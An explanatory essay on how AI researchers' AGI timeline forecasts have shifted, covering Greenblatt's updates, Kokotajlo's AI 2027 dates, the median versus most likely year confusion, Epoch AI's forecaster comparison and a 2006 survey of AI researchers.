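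The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt overestimated and then underestimated the pace of AI progress in little over a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that he had seen fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's turned out to be a little over two hours. He then expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's estimate was much higher. His second forecast was too low because the pace changed after he had adjusted to it.

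Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has also moved his dates back and forth. The project's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quoted his date as "around 2030". By August he gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and in November he expected one in 2027.

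Some reports exaggerated the earlier delay. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. The two can be years apart in a single forecast. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every later year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median could still be 2030, with an even chance that the event happens later.

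We also can't tell whose AGI forecasts to trust from how well they predict short-term progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well, and the later group's small lead could have been due to chance. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. They can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether an AI with those scores could do AI research.

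Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because the forecasts that matter haven't come due. In 2006, organisers of a conference marking 50 years of AI research asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 said never, another 50 said it would take more than 50 years, and only nine expected it within 25 years, by 2031.
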